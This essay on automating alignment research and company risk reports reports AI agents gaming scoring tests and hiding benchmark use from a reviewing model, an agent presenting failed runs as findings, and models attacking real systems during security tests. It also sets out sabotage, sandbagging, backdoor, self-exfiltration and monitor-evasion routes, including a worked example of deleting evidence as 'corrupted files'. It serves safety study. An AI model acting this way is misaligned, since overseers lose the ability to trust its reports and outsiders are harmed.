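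The reason for the plan has also shifted. In 2022 OpenAI mainly argued that AI would eventually do alignment research better than people. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, adds that AI has begun to build itself, so safety research needs the same help to keep pace.

"Do alignment research" is about as broad a task as "help with medical research". It ranges from fixing a bug in an experiment, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, to deciding whether a superhuman system is safe to release, where a mistake could be irreversible. The two sample questions in the debate sketch are much narrower, but few of the companies' statements are that specific.

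### A prize for tasks

In 2022 the non-profit Ought tried to collect the missing details through its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, which offered $200 to $2,000 for each contribution to a dataset of tasks that an AI might do for alignment researchers. People disagreed about whether AI could help much with alignment research before it transformed the world. Wei Dai had asked in 2019 whether the research assistant story was as attractive as the comparison table made it look, while Leike already favoured automating the research. Ought hoped that a list of actual tasks would help settle the disagreement and steer AI development towards those tasks.

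Each entry explained why the task was useful, described what the AI would receive and what it should return, and gave several examples. One entry asked for feedback on alignment proposals:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Some proposals are dead ends or face well-known criticisms, and hearing this early saves wasted work |
| Input | An alignment proposal or a research direction |
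| Output | The usual criticisms of it |
| Example of an input | Keep the AI offline or inside a simulation, and train it with human feedback |
| Example of an output | A clever enough AI could seize control of its reward, or manipulate the people who give feedback |

This improves on "do alignment research" because it specifies the input and the expected output. But the entry doesn't explain how to tell a good criticism from a bad one. The example output is open to dispute, and a better reply to the proposal would not match it. An AI that learned from such examples might learn only which criticisms are popular.

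Ought doesn't appear to have published a finished dataset or any tests of models on it. Current models readily criticize any proposal, so the hard part of this task is now deciding which criticisms are right.

### Scores and judgement

Some research tasks can be scored. For example, if an agent tries to make a model flatter its users less, a benchmark can measure flattery before and after. Other tasks need judgement, such as deciding whether a model that does well on the benchmark will also be honest when far more is at stake.

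The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases much of his case for automation on a similar distinction. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), he calls safe automation "basically the key question for solving alignment". His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that alignment may take far more thinking than people can do themselves, especially if AI advances quickly. He therefore suggests aiming first for what he calls an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best people.

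Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research could fail in several ways. People may be unable to tell good research from bad. A scheming AI might sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas. Or companies may give the research too little time, money and computing power. These failures need different remedies. More computing power would help an honest AI whose work people can check, but it would only give a scheming AI more opportunities to cause harm.

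Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automated alignment research because much alignment research is empirical. An agent can run an experiment, others can repeat it, and a wrong prediction usually becomes obvious. Conceptual research, such as working out what would count as evidence that a superhuman system is trustworthy, has much weaker feedback. He would automate the empirical part first and use the results to make the conceptual part easier. For example, researchers might learn from experiments how to train a model to argue honestly, and people could then rely on its arguments a little more.

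This gives an order of work, but it doesn't follow any particular question from start to finish. The same is true of Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, which has four steps. First, developers get an AI to follow instructions in situations where it could do no serious harm. Second, they make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to dangerous situations. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Carlsmith says this is not a detailed step-by-step solution. The largest omission is how to do the third step, which is the kind of problem people would want an automated researcher to work on.

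### Nine agents and a hidden answer sheet

Two trials at Anthropic in 2026 had much more definite tasks. In the earlier one, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People will be in the weaker model's position if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

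The teacher was a small model that guessed which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and it was often wrong. The student, a model about eight times larger, learned from those guesses. A good training method would let the student do better than its teacher, so the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would be right 80 per cent of the time if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75 per cent has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

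Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. One of their simpler methods, which scored 0.68, first trains the student only on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about. It then trains the student on all the examples with smaller adjustments, so that the unreliable half doesn't undo what the student has learned.

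People still chose the problem, built the tests, hid the correct answers and removed as many shortcuts as they could find. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress.

The agents found shortcuts anyway. They could submit unlimited predictions and saw a score each time. Some changed a single prediction and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a set of programming problems, they ran the programs to see which worked instead of using the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

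The 0.97 is therefore probably inflated, since even an honest agent could keep adjusting its method until it suited that particular test. The top method also worked on mathematics and programming problems the agents hadn't used to develop it, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set the experiment up badly, and mention more promising setups they haven't tried.

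This task also differs from the one it stands in for because its score depends on correct answers that the researchers had and hid. Someone supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have those answers, so they couldn't calculate how much of the gap a method had recovered. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to the weak-teacher problem would make it possible to automate research that has no score. But to know that a solution is general, people would have to judge whether it still works where nobody can measure its results.

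### Ten faults in small models

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a trial with more familiar tasks. Agents had to reduce one fault at a time in a small language model. The last column gives the best method's score:

| Fault | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
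| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
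| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues measure each fault on three to five benchmarks. The gap on each benchmark is the difference between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combine the shares of the gap closed with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks but 5 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 55 per cent and the geometric mean is about 32 per cent.

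Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on the same fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research, chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results, so it can't invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data, takes training data from a more powerful model, or differs from the description in the paper. The agent then has about half an hour on one GPU to train the small model. A separate program scores the result and disqualifies it if the model has become clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

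For every fault, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to larger models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is still very small by current standards.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried more than 150 methods for most of the faults. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct. They suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods at about $4 an hour, and refine what the agents find. Agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

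The monitoring found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others had used benchmark data and concealed this from the model that reviewed their code. The figure covers only detected cheating. Checking the data that agents produce may be even harder, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that training data written by a model can pass a safety screen and still make another model misaligned.

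This trial does well on four of the five questions. It has named tasks, visible steps and ways to catch several kinds of failure, and Anthropic has run it. The stakes are low because a badly trained small model can be deleted. They would rise if a company used the same procedure on its products. In an early study of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with around 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released model on the ten faults. Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish the model's alignment overall. A fault that none of the benchmarks measures could get worse without the agents or the scoring program detecting it.

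### Research that people have to mark

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand, using the standard they apply to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped after their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings.

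They also preferred their own work to better work by people. That is a bad sign for any plan in which one AI checks another's research, at least if both have the same preferences.

Epoch had published an earlier round in October. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models, but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. If an agent made the same mistake while testing whether a model gives out dangerous instructions, more than a fifth of the runs would count as safe behaviour, because an empty answer contains no dangerous instructions. A reader who saw only the final percentage would have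 no reason to suspect the error.

The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, which fits the results at Anthropic. But research can be hard to automate even when progress is easy to score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Progress was simple to measure, and the models used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but the best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the technique's improvement. This was a harder standard than in the weak-teacher trial, where the agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people. An agent that is excellent at searching for variations on known methods may still be poor at finding new ones, and nobody knows how much of alignment needs new methods.

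### When flawed research looks good

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, some of whom helped write the debate sketch, make the most detailed objection to the plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that automated research could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, even if no agent attempts sabotage. The developers would then release a misaligned system by mistake.

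The argument is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. One such task is choosing what to measure. Developers can't put a very advanced system in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in safe tests. Another is deciding which lines of research deserve more resources and whether the research as a whole covers enough. Asking more people doesn't remove a blind spot they share, as with a debate judge's consistent bias, and an agent that learns from people's approval will learn the blind spot too.

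Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that it doesn't apply to their trial, because a benchmark determines whether a method works. That is a good reply for each fault taken separately. But a company might use such agents on all ten faults and then ask another agent to report on whether the model is ready to control industrial equipment. All ten scores may be correct, but no benchmark in the set can show whether they are the right ten for that job or whether they would hold up when the model has real access to machinery. The helpers that checked the ventilator chip left the same kind of gap.

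Carlsmith's broader reply is that people can judge research by how an AI produced it as well as by its results. Developers could test an agent on questions whose answers they know, study its internal workings, and trust it somewhat more on other questions if it reasons carefully and honestly on these. But this depends on the agent reasoning in the same way when nobody knows the answer, which returns to the third step in Carlsmith's picture. Examining how the research was produced would help most with careless mistakes, like Astra's output limit, which a person can recognise quickly after looking at how the experiment was set up.

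### Faster safety and faster AI

An assistant that can do alignment research can usually do other AI research too. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that many of the tasks are ordinary engineering, such as debugging code, running experiments and finding good training data. In one of the prize entry's examples, a proposer suggests an assistant that summarises papers, writes code and helps with proofs, and the expected reply is that it would also speed up the development of more powerful AI.

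METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence about the size of that effect. METR, an evaluation group, spent eleven weeks at the company. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those figures, the pace without AI's help would be roughly 1.2 times the old one.

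The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models in the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. But METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises.

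METR's figure is for the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and there is no comparable figure for alignment. The two trials suggest that agents can speed up the parts of alignment research where results can be scored. If the parts that need judgement continue at the old pace, a company could fix known faults faster and still have less time with each new generation of models to find the faults it has missed.

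The usual reply is that companies have strong commercial reasons to automate AI development anyway, so keeping AI out of alignment research would slow only the safety work. This is convincing for a single company whose competitors will continue regardless, but weaker as a defence of the whole industry, because the companies making the argument are the ones doing the automating. It also doesn't address the concern of one commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, who suspects that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. A company can judge its capabilities progress by its revenue, for example, and can recover from a failed attempt, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and a bad enough failure is permanent. If that is right, hard work on automating alignment research can narrow the gap but not close it.

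A company can still decide how to divide its agents' time. It could give alignment a much larger share than other research, or delay a more capable model until the slower work catches up. To judge whether it is doing so, outsiders would need to know how much computing power goes to alignment agents and which questions those agents are working on. OpenAI at least named a share of its computing power in 2023. The cost per hour in Anthropic's trials measures how cheap the work has become, but not how many agents a company assigns to it.

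## Company risk reports as worked arguments about real models

AI agents already do a lot of work inside the companies that build them. Anthropic says its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily in the spring of 2026 for coding, producing data and other tasks that the model carries out largely by itself. A company that hands over such work has to decide whether its current model is safe enough, without waiting for a general solution to alignment. It explains its reasons in a risk report.

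Unlike a proposal for a future system, a company's risk report covers a particular model as it is actually used. The company argues that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This argument can succeed even if the model isn't aligned, as long as it isn't capable enough to do serious damage or people would catch it in time.

Sam Bowman worked on Anthropic's first report of this kind, a pilot about Claude Opus 4. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), he writes that the report required six months and information from hundreds of people, and that looking at real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

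### The settings and the routes to harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

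The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is about a model that has a lot of access inside a powerful organisation. The model might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The settings are Anthropic itself, other well-funded AI developers and major governments. Anthropic considers eight routes to harm:

| Route | What the model would do | Why Anthropic expects to limit the harm |
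|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Hold back effort across safety research | Unlikely to be catastrophic by itself, and staff might notice |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Sabotage particular results | Monitors would probably catch one of many attempts |
| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses for a later misaligned model to use | The same |
| Poisoned training data | Make future models misaligned | The same |
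| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to outside computers and run there | Staff would probably find and stop it before it did catastrophic harm |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own systems | The same |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Sabotage their work from inside | Outside use is smaller in volume and more cautious |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Distort advice or information | The same |

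Anthropic is less sure about the last two routes. It thinks safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from most misuse of access inside the company, but only "somewhat likely" to do so outside it. The weaker assurance therefore covers major governments, even though the stakes there are among the highest. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) identified major governments and Anthropic itself as the places where a model would probably have the most power.

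The section leaves out honest mistakes. Anthropic counts a model's reasoning as misaligned only if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that careless code therefore doesn't count. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier in 2026, had included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. The narrower scope makes the argument more manageable, but a faulty ventilator chip can kill a patient even if the fault was an honest mistake by the model that designed it.

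### How the argument fits together

Anthropic estimates each risk by asking how likely a kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would go unprevented. It asks this about known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

The company already knows that its models sometimes misbehave to finish a difficult task. It considers the expected harm low because the models seem to be trying to do the job they were given, not pursuing their own aims.

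Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence against widespread, undiscovered misalignment. Earlier models with similar training showed no sign of it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be badly misaligned, the results weren't subtle. Anthropic also thinks its training would be unlikely to produce such a model without signs appearing along the way, and its tests before release found none. The evidence against misalignment that appears only in rare contexts is similar but weaker, since tests may never create those contexts. Mowshowitz points out that one such context could be the model being confident that nobody is testing it.

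Most of this relies on the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act against Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, finding no evidence of such behavior is much less reassuring, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail. Anthropic supports the claim with tests showing that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions.

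A model that could hide its abilities might also recognise these tests and do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz raises this problem, although he thinks the claim is probably true for now. He also points to Anthropic's disclosure that grading during training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable without changing what it does, which matters because that reasoning is a large part of the evidence.

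Together, the claims would support a rating of "very low" for the eight routes, but Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

### Sabotaging one safety experiment

A concrete task makes the second route in the table easier to assess. Suppose staff ask Mythos 5 to measure how often its planned successor lies. Mythos 5 runs 1,000 test conversations, and the successor lies in 60 of them. Mythos 5 deletes 50 of those 60, describes them as corrupted files, and reports that the successor lies about 1 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent. The company then trusts the successor with more than it should.

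Mythos 5 would first have to be inclined to do this. Alignment training is meant to prevent that, and Anthropic's evidence is the absence of such behaviour in earlier models, in training and in tests. The model would also have to keep its plan secret. If it can't plan without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads its reasoning has a chance to catch it.

Anthropic then argues that a model set on sabotage would try many times. Many of the attempts would be monitored, at least one would probably be caught, and staff would respond. The safeguards include automated checks of the model's past activity, reviews of code changes, and systems that block certain actions.

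Suppose monitors have a 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt. If the model tries ten times and the chances are independent, they will catch at least one attempt about 89 per cent of the time. If it tries once, they will probably miss it. A single false result can be enough if the company uses it to decide about the successor. Anthropic recognised this weakness in the pilot report, finding strong reassurance about harm that takes long, reliable and well-hidden effort, but less about harm from one-off actions.

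The chances of catching each attempt may not be independent either. If a monitor accepts "corrupted files" as an explanation once, it may accept it every time, so ten attempts would be hardly easier to catch than one. Staff could also see the deletions and mistake them for carelessness. Mowshowitz has a similar doubt, because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, and sabotage might not look any different. The model may also be working where nobody is watching. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic discloses a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

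If a monitor catches the deletions, staff can rerun the experiment without Mythos 5, which is presumably why Anthropic treats this kind of sabotage as reversible. It stops being reversible once the company has acted on the result, for instance by giving the successor control of its own safety tests.

### Why the risk was low, according to METR

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public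 version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It is therefore good evidence about the quality of the argument, but it isn't based on new tests of the models.

The reason a risk is low matters because some reasons last longer than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company's model has a 1 per cent chance of being severely misaligned and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Another company's model has a 50 per cent chance of being severely misaligned but, if it is, only a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Both models carry a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Now suppose each company trains a more capable successor using the same alignment method. The chance of misalignment stays the same, but a misaligned successor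 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The first company's risk is still 0.5 per cent, while the second's rises to 25 per cent.

On METR's reading, Anthropic is closer to the second company than the wording of its report suggests. The report specifies its settings and covers a model that people use, so it answers questions that most proposals leave open. But it provides much less information about whether the alignment method works in those settings, since a badly aligned model with the same limited abilities might have received the same rating.

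The evidence about abilities has limits too. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. The tasks also measured research skill, while the sabotage in the example mostly requires skill at hiding.

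Bowman had already said in 2025 that models could "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. If he is right, safety has to come partly from the monitoring that METR found unexpectedly weak, because the models' limited abilities aren't enough.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detailed reply. It had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes, none of them to the review's conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

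METR reached a similar verdict on another part of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the equivalent section in February, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

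### Security tests with a real internet connection

A risk report also depends on the company knowing which settings its models are in. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had been wrong about some of them.

Anthropic regularly tests whether its models can break into computers. In a typical test, a model has to find a secret file on a fictional company's network. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but some of the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. Breaking in was the assigned task and would have been harmless in a simulation, but in the actual setting it was an attack on strangers.

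Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one belonging to a security company, whose database the model then entered. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into another company's systems and stopped when it identified them as real, but in most reruns from earlier points it continued.

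In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had believed what they were told. It revised that view in September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

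So the operators were wrong about the setting, and the models behaved badly in the one they were actually in. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious to Anthropic, and none had included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

The mistake about the setting mattered more because Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full abilities, which is reasonable on a sealed network. With the network open, the models had the fewest safeguards when they could do the most damage. The same could happen to the research agent in the debate sketch. Its stakes are low partly because its datacentre has no outside connection, so one wrongly configured machine would undermine that part of the argument even if the debates worked perfectly. "No internet access" in a description of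 a deployment context is a factual claim, so somebody has to test it before and during the work.

A correct description of the deployment context isn't always enough. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic hadn't reviewed those runs when it published its August argument that known misalignment was unlikely to do great harm. At OpenAI, the models were isolated until they found a previously unknown flaw and broke out. A plan for a capable system therefore also has to consider how the system might change its own deployment context.

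These incidents are relevant to the monitoring in the sabotage example. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter that the earliest incident initially known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should be confident that Anthropic would notice sabotage if it missed this.

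Anthropic has since strengthened its monitoring and test environments, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its September assessment reported that new monitors, which can block actions while a model is working, reliably catch behaviour like this. But in an actual case of the "corrupted files" problem, a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

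In a reconstruction of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models took those actions only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation. It has asked METR to investigate the four original incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

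### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Other companies publish some of the same evidence but don't always turn it into an argument about risk. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compares several of their documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's testing, contains substantial evidence about the risk of losing control, including evidence about monitoring. Redwood Research considers Meta's report on its Muse Spark model notably better because Meta combines its evidence into an overall assessment of that risk.

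Meta doesn't mention that misalignment could spread from one copy of a model to others while they are in use. Anthropic discussed this risk in its report on Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research thinks it did so largely well. But the discussion seems to have had little influence on the rest of the report, including its overall risk assessment. Testing a single copy before release is unlikely to reveal this risk, because it depends on how many copies work together and what they can pass to one another.

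Google took part in an outside assessment of the same setting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, particularly the risk that agents could start running without the company's control. An outside group can ask all four companies the same questions, whereas a company that writes its own report also chooses which routes to harm it examines.

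## How to stress-test a proposal against a specific task

Anyone who examines an AI system has to decide which failures to look for. Alignment researchers and safety engineers have developed several ways to make that choice less haphazard, and each can also be used to stress-test a proposal.

### Looking for a story in which the proposal fails

In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he thinks of a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the training method or drops it. The story can be unlikely, but it can't contradict anything he knows about the world. He also rejects a method if the resulting AI would be uncompetitive.

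This is a very high standard, and Christiano guessed that he had a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method that met it. He thinks the standard speeds up the work in one way, because it is often easier to think of one story of failure than to predict how a method will usually behave. He can also test methods on very simple imaginary AI systems, since a method meant to work in every case has to work for those too.

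Christiano adds detail to a story to find out whether it is plausible. In one of his stories, an AI makes plans, and people judge each plan by a predicted video of its results. The AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras. Christiano then gives the story a task by filling in what the developers wanted, which could be the design of a new computing cluster, and what the AI corrupts, which could be the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance.

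Adding detail can also show that a story doesn't work. Christiano once imagined an AI whose model of the world simulated every atom. The model could predict a video perfectly without containing any concept that people would recognise, so nobody could use it to find out whether a camera was showing what was really there. He then noticed that such a simulation is impossible, because it would have to include the computer running it. But the story worked again once he replaced the atoms with larger units that were just as unfamiliar to people. So when a critic's story fails, it is worth checking whether a small change would fix it.

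Rohin Shah asked in a comment how Christiano decides that a story is good enough to count against a method. Christiano replied that he considers a story plausible until someone shows that it isn't. That standard is so low that a critic could use the same story against every proposal, in which the AI learned a rule that worked in all the situations its designers had considered, then met one they hadn't. Christiano would accept this only as a beginning, and would want to know which rule the AI learned, what the new situation was, and why the result was a disaster. Critics must still judge how much detail is enough, so two careful critics could reach different verdicts on the same proposal.

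### A diamond that may not be there

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this method into a game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker looks for a case where the proposal fails.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People say which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

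Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. More cameras would help, but the AI might find a way to fool those too. However, the predictor could hardly predict the video correctly unless its calculations somehow took account of the fake. The builder therefore adds a "reporter", which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

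The builder's first proposal is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, and any tricks it tries are so clumsy that people always know what happened. The reporter learns to give the same answers as those people. The builder hopes the reporter will stay honest when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

The breaker points out that this training could produce two different reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into terms that people use. For example, the predictor might record what occupies each point in space, and the translator would work out from this whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. A "human simulator" instead works out what a person who watched the video would believe.

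| Who runs the vault | What the camera shows | What happened | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | The diamond | Nobody took it | Yes | Yes |
| Weak AI | A thief carrying it away | The thief stole it | No | No |
| Strong AI | The diamond | A thief left a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Only cases like the first two rows occur in training, so both reporters get a perfect score. If people sometimes mislabel a video, the simulator outscores the other reporter, because it copies their mistakes. The breaker wins this round without having to show which reporter is more likely.

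The breaker must meet three conditions: the model must understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer, and have information showing that the answer is wrong. This rules out arguments about borderline cases, such as whether a chipped diamond is still the same diamond.

In the next round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. The camera's software might have 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. If the operator uses weakness 9 and an observer thinks only of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, the observer is fooled. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, as the builder wanted. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses. It does well in training but misses an attack that relies on facts about transistors that no person understands.

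Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification and debate don't solve this even if they work perfectly. AI helpers could teach people the missing science, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. A company that had to pay for that extra computing power would be uncompetitive.

Later proposals have met similar counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding the reporter for more varied answers, since a human simulator says yes whenever the video looks fine. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that would fit the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a newer approach and also uses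 the vault as its test case.

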